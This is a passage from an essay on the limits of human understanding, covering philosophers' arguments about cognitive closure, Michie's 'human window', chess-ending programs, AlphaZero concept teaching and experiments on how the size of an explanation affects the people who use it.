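McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor are concerned with explanations that a mind cannot grasp because it cannot form the necessary concepts, rather than because they have too many parts. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) gives the example of rats, which cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers however long they train. A rat with ten times the memory could store more turns, but it would still be lost in a new maze of the same type because it has no concept of a prime.

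McGinn argues that people cannot grasp how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. He accepts that the brain produces conscious experience through some natural property. But people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and McGinn thinks that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense. He thinks this best explains why the problem still baffles everyone. He says much the same about free will, the self, meaning and knowledge, though he allows that a different sort of mind might find the answers easy.

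In McGinn's account, people understand things through their elements and the laws by which these combine, which is close to what a causal explanation contains. The argument from working memory is therefore about explanations of a sort he believes people can understand, but that are too large, while his own argument is about explanations of another sort. Some questions about the brain might involve too many interacting cells for people to follow, and others might have a type of answer people can't understand, but evidence for one of these limits isn't evidence for the other.

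Chomsky makes a more general argument. He separates problems, which people may one day solve, from mysteries, which they never will. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why mental abilities should be different. He calls the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. Mysteries are relative to the organism, so what baffles people may be instinctive for ants. He adds that people should be grateful for their limits, because an organism whose genes imposed no constraints would be a shapeless blob with no abilities.

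Chomsky also thinks that science has already met one mystery and moved on without solving it. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries wanted to understand the world as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, an idea Newton himself called "so great an Absurdity". Physicists never made sense of it in mechanical terms. Chomsky argues that they lowered their aim from finding a world they could conceive to finding theories they could understand and use.

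Fodor extended the point beyond biology to any finite cognitive system. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report his view that such a system's built-in structure restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent. Fodor also had some sympathy with McGinn's choice of consciousness as an example. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his London Review of Books review of McGinn's book, he wrote that computers show how a mechanism could be rational, but that the better we understand this, the less we see what rationality has to do with consciousness.

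Human minds very likely have some limits of this kind, but it is hard to say where they are. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, accepts that biology constrains science but thinks people are too quick to infer that it puts parts of the world beyond our understanding. The claim that some limits exist would be true even if the only thoughts beyond human reach were ones no scientist ever needed.

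The forum hypothesis suggests how a limit on how much people can hold in mind could become a limit on which concepts they can form. If people can form a concept only while holding all its ingredients in mind, they can't form one with too many ingredients, and this might feel to them much like the rat's predicament. But the hypothesis is about inventing ideas, which is harder than learning them, and nobody has to invent a large concept all at once. One generation can assemble an intermediate idea, and the next can learn it as a chunk. The argument therefore applies only to concepts with no usable intermediate stages, which amount to indivisible systems.

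### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to a property if they could never, even in principle, produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never intuitively grasp it. Neither kind of closure implies the other, so all four combinations are possible.

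| | People can grasp a theory of it | People cannot grasp the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| **They can produce the true theory** | Successful science that makes sense | Successful science that never makes sense |
| **They cannot produce the true theory** | A false theory that makes sense | The mystery McGinn describes |

McGinn wants to show that humans cannot form a correct theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry say his evidence is that the problem is numbingly difficult and makes the head spin. This is evidence about psychology, and it fits just as well with a correct theory that humans can form but not intuitively grasp. Quantum mechanics may already be such a theory. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, while many of them say that nobody really understands it.

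Geometry supplies a case that anyone can check. A tesseract is the four-dimensional version of a cube, and probably nobody can picture one. Yet a cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, with *n* edges meeting at each, and every edge has two ends. The number of edges is therefore

*n* × 2ⁿ ÷ 2,

which gives 12 for an ordinary cube and 32 for a tesseract. The reader now has a true and justified belief about an object that they can't imagine.

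McGinn could answer that he never relied on bewilderment alone. He accepts that people have access to modern physics, strange as it is, so he cannot mean strangeness by closure. He might say that physicists had a theory, however bewildering, whereas nobody has even a candidate theory of consciousness. That distinction is fair, but the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence that there will never be one, especially as Vlerick and Boudry complain that he ignores the findings of neuroscience.

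Vlerick and Boudry's objection has much less force against the argument from working memory. The conclusion of that argument is only that people will never hold the true theory of an indivisible system in mind, which leaves open whether they could produce it. Vlerick and Boudry allow for this limit, called psychological closure, but think it matters little, because a theory can be true and well tested whether or not anybody feels they understand it. The argument therefore still stands, but its conclusion is more modest than the phrase "cognitive closure" suggests.

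Boudry and colleagues are also hopeful that people can come to grasp strange theories intuitively. The moving Earth and invisible germs once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does today. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, but experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate. Metaphors help, and one can build on another. Newton made the solar system seem less strange by comparing an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain, and physicists later explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system.

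These examples are encouraging about people's ability to grasp strange ideas, but a strange idea can have few parts. "The Earth moves," for example, has only two. Getting used to an idea makes it less shocking, but it reduces the number of things a person has to consider only if those things can be grouped into chunks. A metaphor likewise relies on a structure people already know, such as a small body circling a big one. If a system has no familiar structure, a metaphor for it will be either inaccurate or as complicated as the system itself.

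### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects permanent limits on what people can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his answer to the suggestion that some parts of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. He says people can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He argues that brains and computers are universal, meaning that any of them could carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and storage. He regards the claim that other minds could understand things that people couldn't, even with the help of computers, as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

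Boudry and colleagues similarly compare the modern computer with one of its ancestors, the adding machine, which has rigid limits that the computer does not share. Other animals may be like the adding machine and people like the computer. If so, the rat's limits in the maze are a poor guide to what people can understand.

A commenter on the same post objects that computing a result is different from understanding it. His example is the Ackermann function, which has three short rules:

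A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1)
A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1)).

Each step in computing the Ackermann function A(m, n) is trivial, and A(3, 3) is only 61. But A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody could ever write out A(5, 5) in full. A person with unlimited time and paper could compute it by applying the rules, but would finish with no more insight than at the start. Conversely, someone who works out the general pattern can tell that A(5, 5) is odd without computing it.

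A defender of Deutsch should accept this and reply that Deutsch's hopes rest on the search for better explanations, which computing only helps to find. Someone who sees why A(5, 5) must be odd, for example, has found a better explanation than the rules alone provide. But this reply works only where a better explanation exists. The lamp with ten switches has none, and universality does not create one.

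Chomsky's own answer to Deutsch is that an infinite search can still have limits. There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the integers are infinite but do not include all the real numbers. Endless progress is therefore compatible with permanent gaps. This does not quite answer Deutsch, who claims that the human repertoire of explanations is complete, not merely endless. English speakers, after all, can learn Greek. However, nobody has defined a universal ability to explain as precisely as mathematicians have defined a universal computer. It is easy enough to imagine a mind that could produce many explanations but not all of them.

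### Notebooks, computers and colleagues

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the mind literally extends beyond the skull, into notebooks and other things that people think with. If someone relies on a notebook as smoothly as others rely on memory, it seems arbitrary to count only what is inside the head. If the mind does extend this way, its capacity has no obvious ceiling, and the premise that capacity is fixed is false. Boudry and colleagues don't commit to this theory, but they think the limits of an isolated brain are the wrong thing to worry about, because people use tools to do what nobody could do unaided, such as model the climate. Since these tools can be combined in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues challenge the pessimists to show that no possible combination will ever help.

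A believer in the limit can grant that the notebook is part of the mind but argue that it only adds storage, as long-term memory does. The academics who failed on five-way interactions had the graphs in front of them, so storage was not what they lacked. To raise the number of parts that are considered together, a tool would have to combine them itself, as a climate model does. One can then say that the scientist and the computer jointly grasp the climate, but the scientist is no closer to understanding for herself why it behaves as it does.

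People can also extend their understanding by relying on one another. Boudry and colleagues accept that probably no single scientist understands everything behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but say that the scientific community does. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals can understand. This division of work succeeds when each specialist can summarize their part for the others. If ten people tried to understand the lamp by taking one switch each, they would have nothing useful to report, because what each switch does depends on the other nine.

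Dennett's main complaint is that pessimists mistake the limits of their present imagination for permanent ones. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), his review of McGinn, he credits computer simulation with greatly enlarging the range of models of the mind that scientists can investigate. He later added that as soon as someone frames a question and declares it unanswerable, they have started the inquiry that may prove them wrong. This is good advice for researchers, and McGinn would be unwise to assume that every future simulation will fail. But even a short question, such as "How do these ten switches control the lamp?", can have a very long answer, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that people can grasp the answer.

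Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn claims to know more than his own theory allows. To be sure that people will never understand consciousness, he would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not match. Chomsky sees no contradiction in people studying the limits of their own understanding, and suggests that experiments might help to locate those limits. He is clearly right when the limit is on how much a person can hold in mind. Mathematicians know how many digits A(4, 2) has without holding them all in mind, and someone could likewise know that an explanation was too big to grasp without having grasped it.

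The pessimists' record still gives some reason for caution about declaring explanations permanently out of reach. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien visitors 40,000 years ago who conclude that humans will never understand curved space, because their brains evolved among slow objects in weak gravity. The aliens would have been wrong, though human biology has hardly changed since then. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if science does meet a limit, progress will get steadily harder, like sinking into a swamp, rather than stop suddenly, like hitting a wall. That seems likely for science as a whole. The limit on a single mental step looks more abrupt, since experienced readers of graphs struggled with four causes and were reduced to guessing with five.

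### What "permanently" means

How many explanations are permanently out of reach depends on what people want to do with them. If people want to hold one in mind, the argument applies to any explanation that is too large for working memory and can't be broken into parts, and writing it down doesn't help.

The main limit on following an explanation step by step is time. A person who checked one step every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would check about 2.5 billion steps. One person could not follow a longer explanation, but a team could divide the checking even where it could not divide the understanding. To use an explanation, people need only the part relevant to their task, as physicists do when they calculate with quantum mechanics. They can also accept almost any explanation on trust if they have good reason to rely on its source. Working memory puts no permanent limit on using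 explanations or accepting them on trust.

Which explanations are out of reach also depends on who is trying to grasp them. If future brain implants or drugs let people hold more parts in mind, some explanations would come within reach. Others would always remain out of reach, because even for someone who could understand a lamp with ten switches, there could be a lamp with too many. Lange and Kording similarly argue that the world is so complicated that any thinker of finite capacity, human or artificial, will have to ignore some of it, however much that capacity is scaled up.

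The argument supports the claim that every finite mind has some explanation too large for it. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a single explanation is too large for every finite mind, since a large enough mind could hold any particular finite explanation. Fodor's claim about bounded minds is like the first claim, but extended from the size of explanations to their kind. So an indivisible explanation may be permanently beyond people with brains like today's without being beyond everyone who might ever exist. People with larger minds would have trouble sharing it, though they could give ordinary people a simplified version, a long list of steps, or their word that it was true.

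## Programs a person can both understand and carry out

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. This range lies between descriptions of a task that can be short but far too laborious to apply and those that are easy to apply but explain nothing. He looked for this window in chess endings, which have so few pieces that programmers can build programs of both kinds and compare them.

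### Queen against rook

In one chess ending, one player has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. The player with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* compares four kinds of program that can play this ending.

One is a table of the best move in every legal position, which Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed in the 1970s. It has about 4 million entries, leaving out symmetrical cases. Anyone could use a printed copy. At 400 entries a page it would fill 10,000 pages, but a reader could find any entry within 22 looks by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The reader would play perfectly without learning why any of the moves was good, because each entry contains only a position and a move.

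At the other extreme, a program can contain only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. It tries every move, every reply and so on until the game ends. A person can easily understand this program and check that it is correct, but cannot carry it out. Most positions are many moves from the end of the game, and even looking 12 moves ahead (six by each side) means considering 20¹² sequences, or about 4 quadrillion, if each player has about 20 moves to choose from at each turn.

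A chess expert can shorten the search by dividing the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then needs a few rules for recognising the current stage, and searches only as far as the next goal. Four stages of three moves each would involve 4 × 20³ = 32,000 sequences, and a person who ignored obviously bad moves would consider far fewer. The last kind of program starts from the table, groups positions that have the same best move, and replaces each group with a rule for recognising it.

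Van Emden and Vellino place both of these compromises inside the human window, but they offer no trial with people as evidence. A compromise can also fall outside the window. If an expert divided the ending into a very large number of stages, a person could understand the program but not carry it out. Other compromises are hard to understand. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that learned to classify positions in chess endings with decision trees so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

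There is an economic reason to expect good programs to lie between the extremes. As a table is compressed further, each extra unit of computing saves less memory, and as more results are stored to speed up a search, each extra unit of memory saves less time. Van Emden and Vellino conclude that in an idealised market for computers, the cheapest program would be a compromise between the two. But the cheapest way of grouping positions may not make sense to a chess player.

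For some tasks, such as predicting the lamp with ten randomly wired switches, there is almost certainly no program in the human window, the range of programs a person can both understand and carry out. Michie thought program designers should find out whether their task has a human window and, if it does, keep the program inside it.

### Two masters in Toronto

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against Thompson's table. Masters can ordinarily count on winning this ending against any human opponent, but Berliner and Day tried many times and failed.

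They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. According to Michie, whose account van Emden and Vellino quote, neither the program nor Thompson could provide them, because the table contained only moves, not ideas or goals. Michie concluded that the program had "no conceptual interface".

Masters may have found the ending easy against people partly because people defend it badly. Rubery writes in his newspaper column, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, that tournament defenders usually do not know how to make the win as difficult as possible. So the Toronto result shows that the two masters' ideas about the ending were incomplete, but not that they could never have learned better ones.

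A year later the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the ending twice against Belle, a chess computer equipped with such a table. He had 50 moves to make progress, because a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the first game, Browne conceded the draw after 45 moves. He came better prepared to the rematch, and Rubery reports that he won the rook on move 50. In *Browne v Belle*, an online commentary on the games, DavidMMIX attributes the win to a tactic that Browne repeated over the last 16 moves, each time reaching a position in which Belle would have been better off not moving.

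Browne's win is good evidence that a person can find ideas that work against a perfect defence. It is weaker evidence that the whole ending lies within the human window, because he won only once and with no moves to spare.

### The rolling mill at Hoogovens

Michie wanted to use chess endings to study a problem that had already appeared in industry. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill that passed hot slabs of steel through a series of rollers to make thin sheet. Each set of rollers had to run faster than the one before, and wrong speeds could cause extremely expensive stoppages. Human operators had not controlled the speeds well enough, and there were accurate mathematical models of the process, so the company gave the job to a computer. When the results were still unsatisfactory, it kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected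 trouble was coming.

This arrangement failed too. Van Emden and Vellino, summarising a 1977 article in *New Scientist*, say that the operators could not make sense of how the mill behaved under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when the computer was working more accurately than they could. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they did not intervene when they needed to. They could not tell an unfamiliar but correct adjustment from a fault, which a supervisor has to be able to do.

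Michie blamed programmers who think only about performance, and expected similar trouble in air-traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power. The story fits his explanation, but it includes no figures, and other causes are possible. The operators may have lost their sense of how the mill behaved once they stopped running it themselves, or their instruments may not have shown them what they needed. An engineer could presumably have checked the mathematical models line by line, but that would not have helped an operator who had to decide quickly whether to take over.

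### Measuring the window

Ai and colleagues propose two measures of where the human window ends, so that researchers can tell whether a program lies inside it. Together, the measures define what they call a cognitive window. Both apply to strategies that a computer has learned from examples and expressed as logical rules.

The first measure is the number of strategies a learner might have to choose from. Suppose that every rule follows one of *m* templates and has a conclusion and at most *j* conditions, and that there are *p* terms to fill these places. There are then up to *m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ possible rules, so the number of possible strategies with *n* rules is up to

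*B* = (*m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ.

*B* is the limit for a group in which *n* is the largest number of rules that everybody can understand. Ai and colleagues predict that when a strategy comes from a set of more than *B* possibilities, explaining it will make people perform worse than if they had received no explanation.

In the student group, for example, *m* was 4, *p* was 2, *j* was 2 and *n* was 4. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32⁴ (about a million) possible strategies.

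The second measure is roughly the number of symbols a person has to keep track of while carrying out a strategy. In noughts and crosses, a board counts as 10 symbols, one for its name and one for each of its nine squares. Suppose it is X's turn in this position.

| X | X | O |
|---|---|---|
| – | X | – |
| O | – | O |

X can win by playing in the middle of the bottom row. To work out the cost of this move, one first counts the question of which board can come next. It costs 12: one for the name of the action, 10 for the present board and one for the unknown new board. The answer costs 21, because it contains the name of the action and two complete boards. Noting that the search has succeeded costs one more, and the total is

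12 + 21 + 1 = 34.

According to Ai and colleagues, an explanation can help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem with the minimum knowledge, which in this game is how to move and how to recognise a win. An explanation of how to win in one move cannot meet this condition, because "make a move that wins" requires exactly that knowledge.

A new concept can help people understand and carry out a strategy for winning noughts and crosses in two moves. A player has a pair when two of their marks lie in a line whose third square is empty. The rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player doesn't need to think through every reply.

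The rule for winning in three moves is longer. You make a move that gives you exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, and after the block you must have no pairs but be able to win in two moves. Written as a logical program, this takes seven rules, and the same formula gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion, possible strategies.

The cost measure leaves out the work of finding the pairs. That is reasonable for an experienced player, who may see a pair as a single chunk, but a beginner has to check eight lines. As with relational complexity, the effort required depends on what the person has already learned.

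### The Island Game

Most adults already play noughts and crosses well, so Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game. The game has nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking every territory on one island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses but are much harder to recognise.

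The researchers recruited 90 people online. Each participant first chose moves in 15 positions: five that could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was correct. Half the participants also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from the computer's rules. Finally, everyone faced 15 more positions, rotated or mirrored versions of the first set. The main analysis covered 58 people whose initial scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

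Explanations made no clear difference to wins in one move. People who had seen explanations did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but worse on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues think explanations did harm because people learned only part of the three-move rule. This is plausible, since a player who remembers only "make one pair" has a rule that often leads to bad moves, and might do better by just looking at the board.

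The written answers also suggest that people did not learn the whole rule. Some participants, including a separate group of students, described the strategies behind some of their moves. None of their 86 answers about wins in three moves was clear and complete. Yet 48% to 74% of the moves they described were correct, depending on the group, even though the researchers had deliberately asked more about wrong and hesitant moves. Some of the correct moves may have been lucky guesses, but the pattern resembles the sugar factory experiments, in which people could control a system without being able to describe it.

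These results warrant caution. The main comparison included only nine students, seven who saw explanations and two who did not, and showed no significant effect among them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates, schoolchildren and people recruited online, found no consistent effect either. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They may be right, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

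Testing three lengths of win also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. A common precaution is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.017. The harm from explanations is statistically significant at this stricter threshold, but the benefit is not.

The limit on the number of strategies has a more basic problem, because the researchers estimated it from the same experiment. They set it at two rules for the online participants and four for the students, based on how much of the three-move rule people described. The seven-rule strategy exceeded both limits, but the researchers had not predicted this before the experiment.

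The experiment also cannot show whether the number of possible strategies matters in itself. Each extra rule multiplied that number by 32 and also made the explanation longer, so length alone could have caused the difficulty. The explanation also gave participants the strategy, so they did not have to search for it. A better test would fix the limit beforehand and vary the number of possible strategies while keeping the explanations equally long.

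### Teaching the parts first

If a strategy is too long to learn all at once, a teacher can start with one of its parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this by teaching people to sort fruits by weight with a balance. The weights were hidden, so people had to compare the fruits two at a time.

Half of the participants first learned to merge two rows of fruit, each already ordered by weight, and then to sort a single jumbled row. The other half learned to sort first. To merge the rows, a person compares the lightest remaining fruit in each, takes the lighter one, and repeats. Within each half, some people saw explanations of merging and others did not.

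Merging is useful for sorting because one can start with single fruits, merge them into ordered pairs, merge the pairs into fours, and so on. In the computer's version, a learner who can already merge needs three more rules to sort, with eight terms to choose from, while one who cannot merge needs five rules, with six terms to choose from. A rough count of the possibilities is 8³ = 512 for the first learner and 6⁵ = 7,776 for the second. The theory therefore predicts that people will sort better if they learn to merge first.

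They did (p = 0.001) in an analysis of 79 people in four groups of about 20. The explanations did not significantly affect how well people merged or sorted.

Some participants also seem to have rediscovered standard methods from computer science that nobody had taught them. Among those who learned to merge first without explanations, the number who at some point used something like merge sort, the method just described, rose from two during training to nine in the final test. Among those who learned to merge first with explanations, the number using something like quicksort rose from seven to 13. Quicksort divides the items into a lighter and a heavier group, then sorts each separately.

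Timing may partly explain the advantage of learning to merge first. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned to sort first then spent time on merging and had longer to forget. Ai and colleagues accept that timing may have contributed, but argue that memory alone would not explain why people changed their methods. However, they inferred those methods indirectly, by matching the order in which people weighed the fruits with the order that various computer programs would have used. Between 20% and 36% of the final attempts in each group matched none of the programs.

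### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers already knew how to win at noughts and crosses and how to sort, but an explanation is harder to get from a machine that plays better than any human. A table for all of chess would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, by one estimate that van Emden and Vellino cite, so nobody can make one. Strong programs can show a grandmaster a better move, but the grandmaster may not see why it is better.

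DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that human players did not yet have and could learn.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a concept they didn't know in advance, they took AlphaZero's preferred line of play from a position and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. They then had a computer find a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher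 score at each step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the comparison.

Most lists found in this way would be of little use to a player, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if training a second program on positions that illustrated it made that program better at playing such positions. The concept also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

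In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king. Most players would make a capture and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's edge of the board and regroups the pieces on the other side. This gives Black time to respond but is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

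Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn these concepts. They attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The scores below come from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper.

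| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

If the puzzles were divided equally among the three stages, the grandmasters would have solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. Their combined score would have risen from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. If teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The researchers had also selected concepts that seemed teachable, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

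The scores measure whether the grandmasters could use the concepts, not whether they could explain them. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, though people often overestimate their own understanding. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as chess players normally learn chunks, and might find it hard to put what they learned into words.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such knowledge may be hard to explain in familiar terms. The study examined another chess network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Schut and colleagues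 likewise found signs of concepts absent from human games in AlphaZero's later layers, and took their new concepts from those layers.

The grandmasters' results suggest that people may be able to learn a concept that has no match in the human vocabulary. But the grandmasters had spent most of their lives learning chess patterns, and a beginner who studied the same puzzles would probably have gained much less. The study also taught them only a few of AlphaZero's concepts. To play as AlphaZero does, they would still need the rest of the network and its search.

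## Experiments on how the size of an explanation affects its users

Few people will study a program's concepts as closely as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's. Most users of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from examples to make predictions, see a short explanation on a screen and have a few minutes to act on it. Researchers have varied the size of such explanations and measured what people could do with them.

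One of the main measures in these experiments is simulatability, which is how well a person given a model or its explanation can work out the model's output. The experimenter shows someone an input, such as the details of an apartment, asks what the model will predict, and compares the answer with the model's actual prediction. A right answer shows that the person can follow or use the explanation, but not that they can hold all of it in mind.

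### Rules for feeding aliens

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a list of rules hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand, in a form that computers can learn from data. In one setting, the rules described which foods an alien liked in various circumstances, and in the other, which drugs suited its symptoms. They used aliens to keep participants from relying on what they already knew.

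Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, give a miniature example from an earlier version of the study. In plain English, its rules are:

1. On a rainy weekend, the alien is sad.
2. Spinach and chocolate both give the alien gas, which it hates.
3. A sad alien wants either vegetables with candy, or spices.

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the computer recommends carrots and a lollipop. A reader checking this first combines the day and the weather to conclude that the alien is sad, and has to remember that conclusion while finding the rule about sad aliens. The reader then judges whether the meal satisfies that rule, which depends on whether it contains vegetables, candy or spices. Those three facts and the judgment make four variables, about as many as people can consider at once. Finally, the reader remembers the judgment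 while checking the meal for spinach and chocolate.

The list includes nine things: the weekend, the rain, the alien's two conditions and five kinds of food. That is too many to keep in mind, but the rules stay on the screen and no step involves more than about four of them.

Lage and colleagues asked participants to do three kinds of task with their lists: choose something that would suit the alien, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one circumstance would change the verdict. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a practice test and appeared to have stayed on task. The table gives their estimates of how much each kind of complexity slowed people down.

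| What the researchers increased | Range | Extra seconds for each one (food) | Extra seconds for each one (drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts, such as "sad" | 1 to 5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Kinds of food or drug named in a rule's conclusion | 2 to 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Times a condition appeared in the list | 2 to 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time. By these estimates, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings. The effects of longer lists and longer conclusions were significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither.

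None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly. A long list of rules may therefore lead people to make more mistakes only when they are in a hurry.

The comparison between concepts and lines is not quite fair, however, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. The six seconds therefore include the time for an extra step of reasoning. This fits Halford and colleagues' view that a problem's length matters less than what its steps require.

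Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help. Some lists defined each concept on its own line and then used its name, while others spelled out the conditions wherever they mattered. People were about 8 seconds slower with the names in the food setting and 13 seconds slower in the drug setting. The researchers call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but the participants had not yet learned to treat them as single items. A newcomer has to look up a name like "sad", though it might well save time for someone who had used the same rules for a month.

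### Apartments with too many bathrooms

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them notice when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw only the features and the prediction. The other half could also see how the model worked. For example, the two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount. The two models gave the same rounded prices for almost every apartment,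 so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

To measure simulatability, the researchers calculated

simulation error = |*m* − *u*|,

where *m* is the price the model predicted and *u* is the participant's guess at that prediction. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's workings made the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights made the largest, larger even than people who saw no weights at all. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but they found the same thing in a second experiment with 750 new people.

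Seeing how the simple model worked did not make people follow it more closely, even though its predictions for ordinary apartments were more accurate than their own estimates.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the first experiment included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced the apartment. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

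In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again without the warning, but there was no clear difference with it.

Attention probably explains this result better than information overload, the explanation Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights should fit easily in working memory. People who were busy with the model's arithmetic may not have looked carefully at the apartment, and one sentence was enough to redirect their attention. If so, transparency did harm here for a different reason than explanations did in the Island Game, where people seem to have learned only part of a long rule.

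The researchers themselves found the weights very useful. They used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice, and they say this would have been harder with a model they could not inspect. They knew how such models work and were looking for a flaw, whereas the participants were estimating prices for a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50.

These experiments used one type of model and one neighbourhood, and the models differed in more than their number of features. The larger model subtracted money for each additional room to allow for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms, which may have confused people regardless of how many features the model had.

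### How many concepts people will accept

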